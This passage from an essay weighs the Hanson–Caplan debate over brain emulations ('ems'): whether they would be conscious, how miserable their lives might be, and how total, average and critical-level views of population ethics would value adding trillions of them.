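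Caplan thinks employers could use pain even on skilled ems who can't quit, since fear of execution strongly motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson doesn't rule out slavery, but replies that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He expects ems to resemble the few hundred most productive people today, who have other motives. This makes routine torture unlikely in skilled jobs, but doesn't exclude cruelty that costs an employer nothing.

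Asking the ems might not settle the matter. In *Is Life Worth Living?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, one speaker argued that people cling to life irrationally because they are in denial about death, so their wish to go on living is weak evidence that life is good. Hanson answered that people make such accusations of bias too freely. A more specific reason to doubt the ems' answers is that the minds most willing to be copied would soon be the most numerous, so nearly all ems might say they wanted to exist, even if their lives were bad by other standards.

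Many ems could also be miserable even if the average em had a good life. If one in a thousand of the ten trillion ems had a terrible life, there would be ten billion such lives, as many as there are humans in the example. On the total view, enough happy ems would make up for them. *The weight of suffering* (2022) presents an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. One premise is that adding any number of good lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with them. Anyone who accepts the argument would have to know how bad the worst em lives were, even if the average were high.

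### Caplan's denial that ems are conscious

Caplan doubts that ems would have any welfare to measure. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, he wrote that their lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if they were conscious, but he saw no reason why simulations would be conscious. He had written at Econlib in 2011 that if robots have no mental states, they can't consume wages any more than a toaster can eat bread. *Is It Really Conscious?*, also on Bet On It, argues that if AI systems feel nothing, sacrificing human welfare for theirs is nonsense, and preferring trillions of them to the present human world could be the worst moral mistake ever.

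People directly experience only their own consciousness and infer everyone else's. Caplan argues in Bet On It's *A Philosophical Bet* that dissecting a brain could never justify inferring that a program simulating it is conscious. He writes that you can put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, but not a simulated one. The comparison is convincing if consciousness, like wetness, depends on what something is made of, but it fails if consciousness depends on what a brain does, because a simulated calculator really does calculate.

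Hanson replies in *Beware Concept Intuitions*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan relies on a feeling that nothing can be both mind and matter. Human concepts evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, and categories that seem separate may overlap in reality. This argument weakens Caplan's case, but it isn't evidence that ems are conscious.

One of Caplan's readers asked at Econlib (2016) why ems would be perfect substitutes for human minds in everything except consciousness. This is probably the harder objection for Caplan. An accurate emulation would say it was conscious, because it would simulate the brain activity that makes a human say so. Another reader suggested that engineers could remove self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be removed while the rest kept working.

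Caplan also thinks an upload of him wouldn't be him, a view Hanson attacks in *Philosophy Kills*, on Overcoming Bias. Even if Caplan is right, the upload could still be a new person with its own life.

### Gain, loss or irrelevance

The table shows how adding a very large number of ems changes the value of the world, apart from any effect on humans. It assumes that humans have good lives and that all ems are equally well off.

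| Ems' lives | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Better than human lives and above the critical level | gain | gain | gain |
| Worse than human lives but above the critical level | gain | loss | gain |
| Worth living but below both human lives and the critical level | gain | loss | loss |
| Not worth living | loss | loss | loss |

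If ems have no experience, the growth is good or bad only through its effects on humans and any other beings with interests. In that case, Caplan expects a very bright future, because humans would own the machines. One of his readers pointed out that Hanson might consider the same world terrible, because vast numbers of minds could have existed instead of the mindless robots.

Their disagreement is clearest in the scores from 0 to 10 that Hanson gave to possible futures at Caplan's request. Caplan published them at Econlib (2016). Hanson gave a 2 to humanity continuing without AI until it dies out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the age of em with a decent chance of going further. If biological humans died out a year into that age, he would still give it 4.9. The loss of biological humanity (0.1) is thus a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the age of em (3). Caplan wrote that robots wiping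 out humanity would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the whole future is worth so much, and that Caplan's horror makes sense only if moral value depends on what kind of atoms a creature is made of.

Someone who thinks Caplan is probably right still can't leave the ems out. In the example with welfare levels of 100, 110 and 1, the em economy gives ten billion humans 10 more units each, or 100 billion in total. If the ten trillion ems are conscious, they have 10 trillion units in total. On the total view, a 1 percent chance that they are conscious therefore adds as much expected welfare as the entire gain to humans. If each em's welfare were −1 instead of 1, the same chance would cancel that gain.
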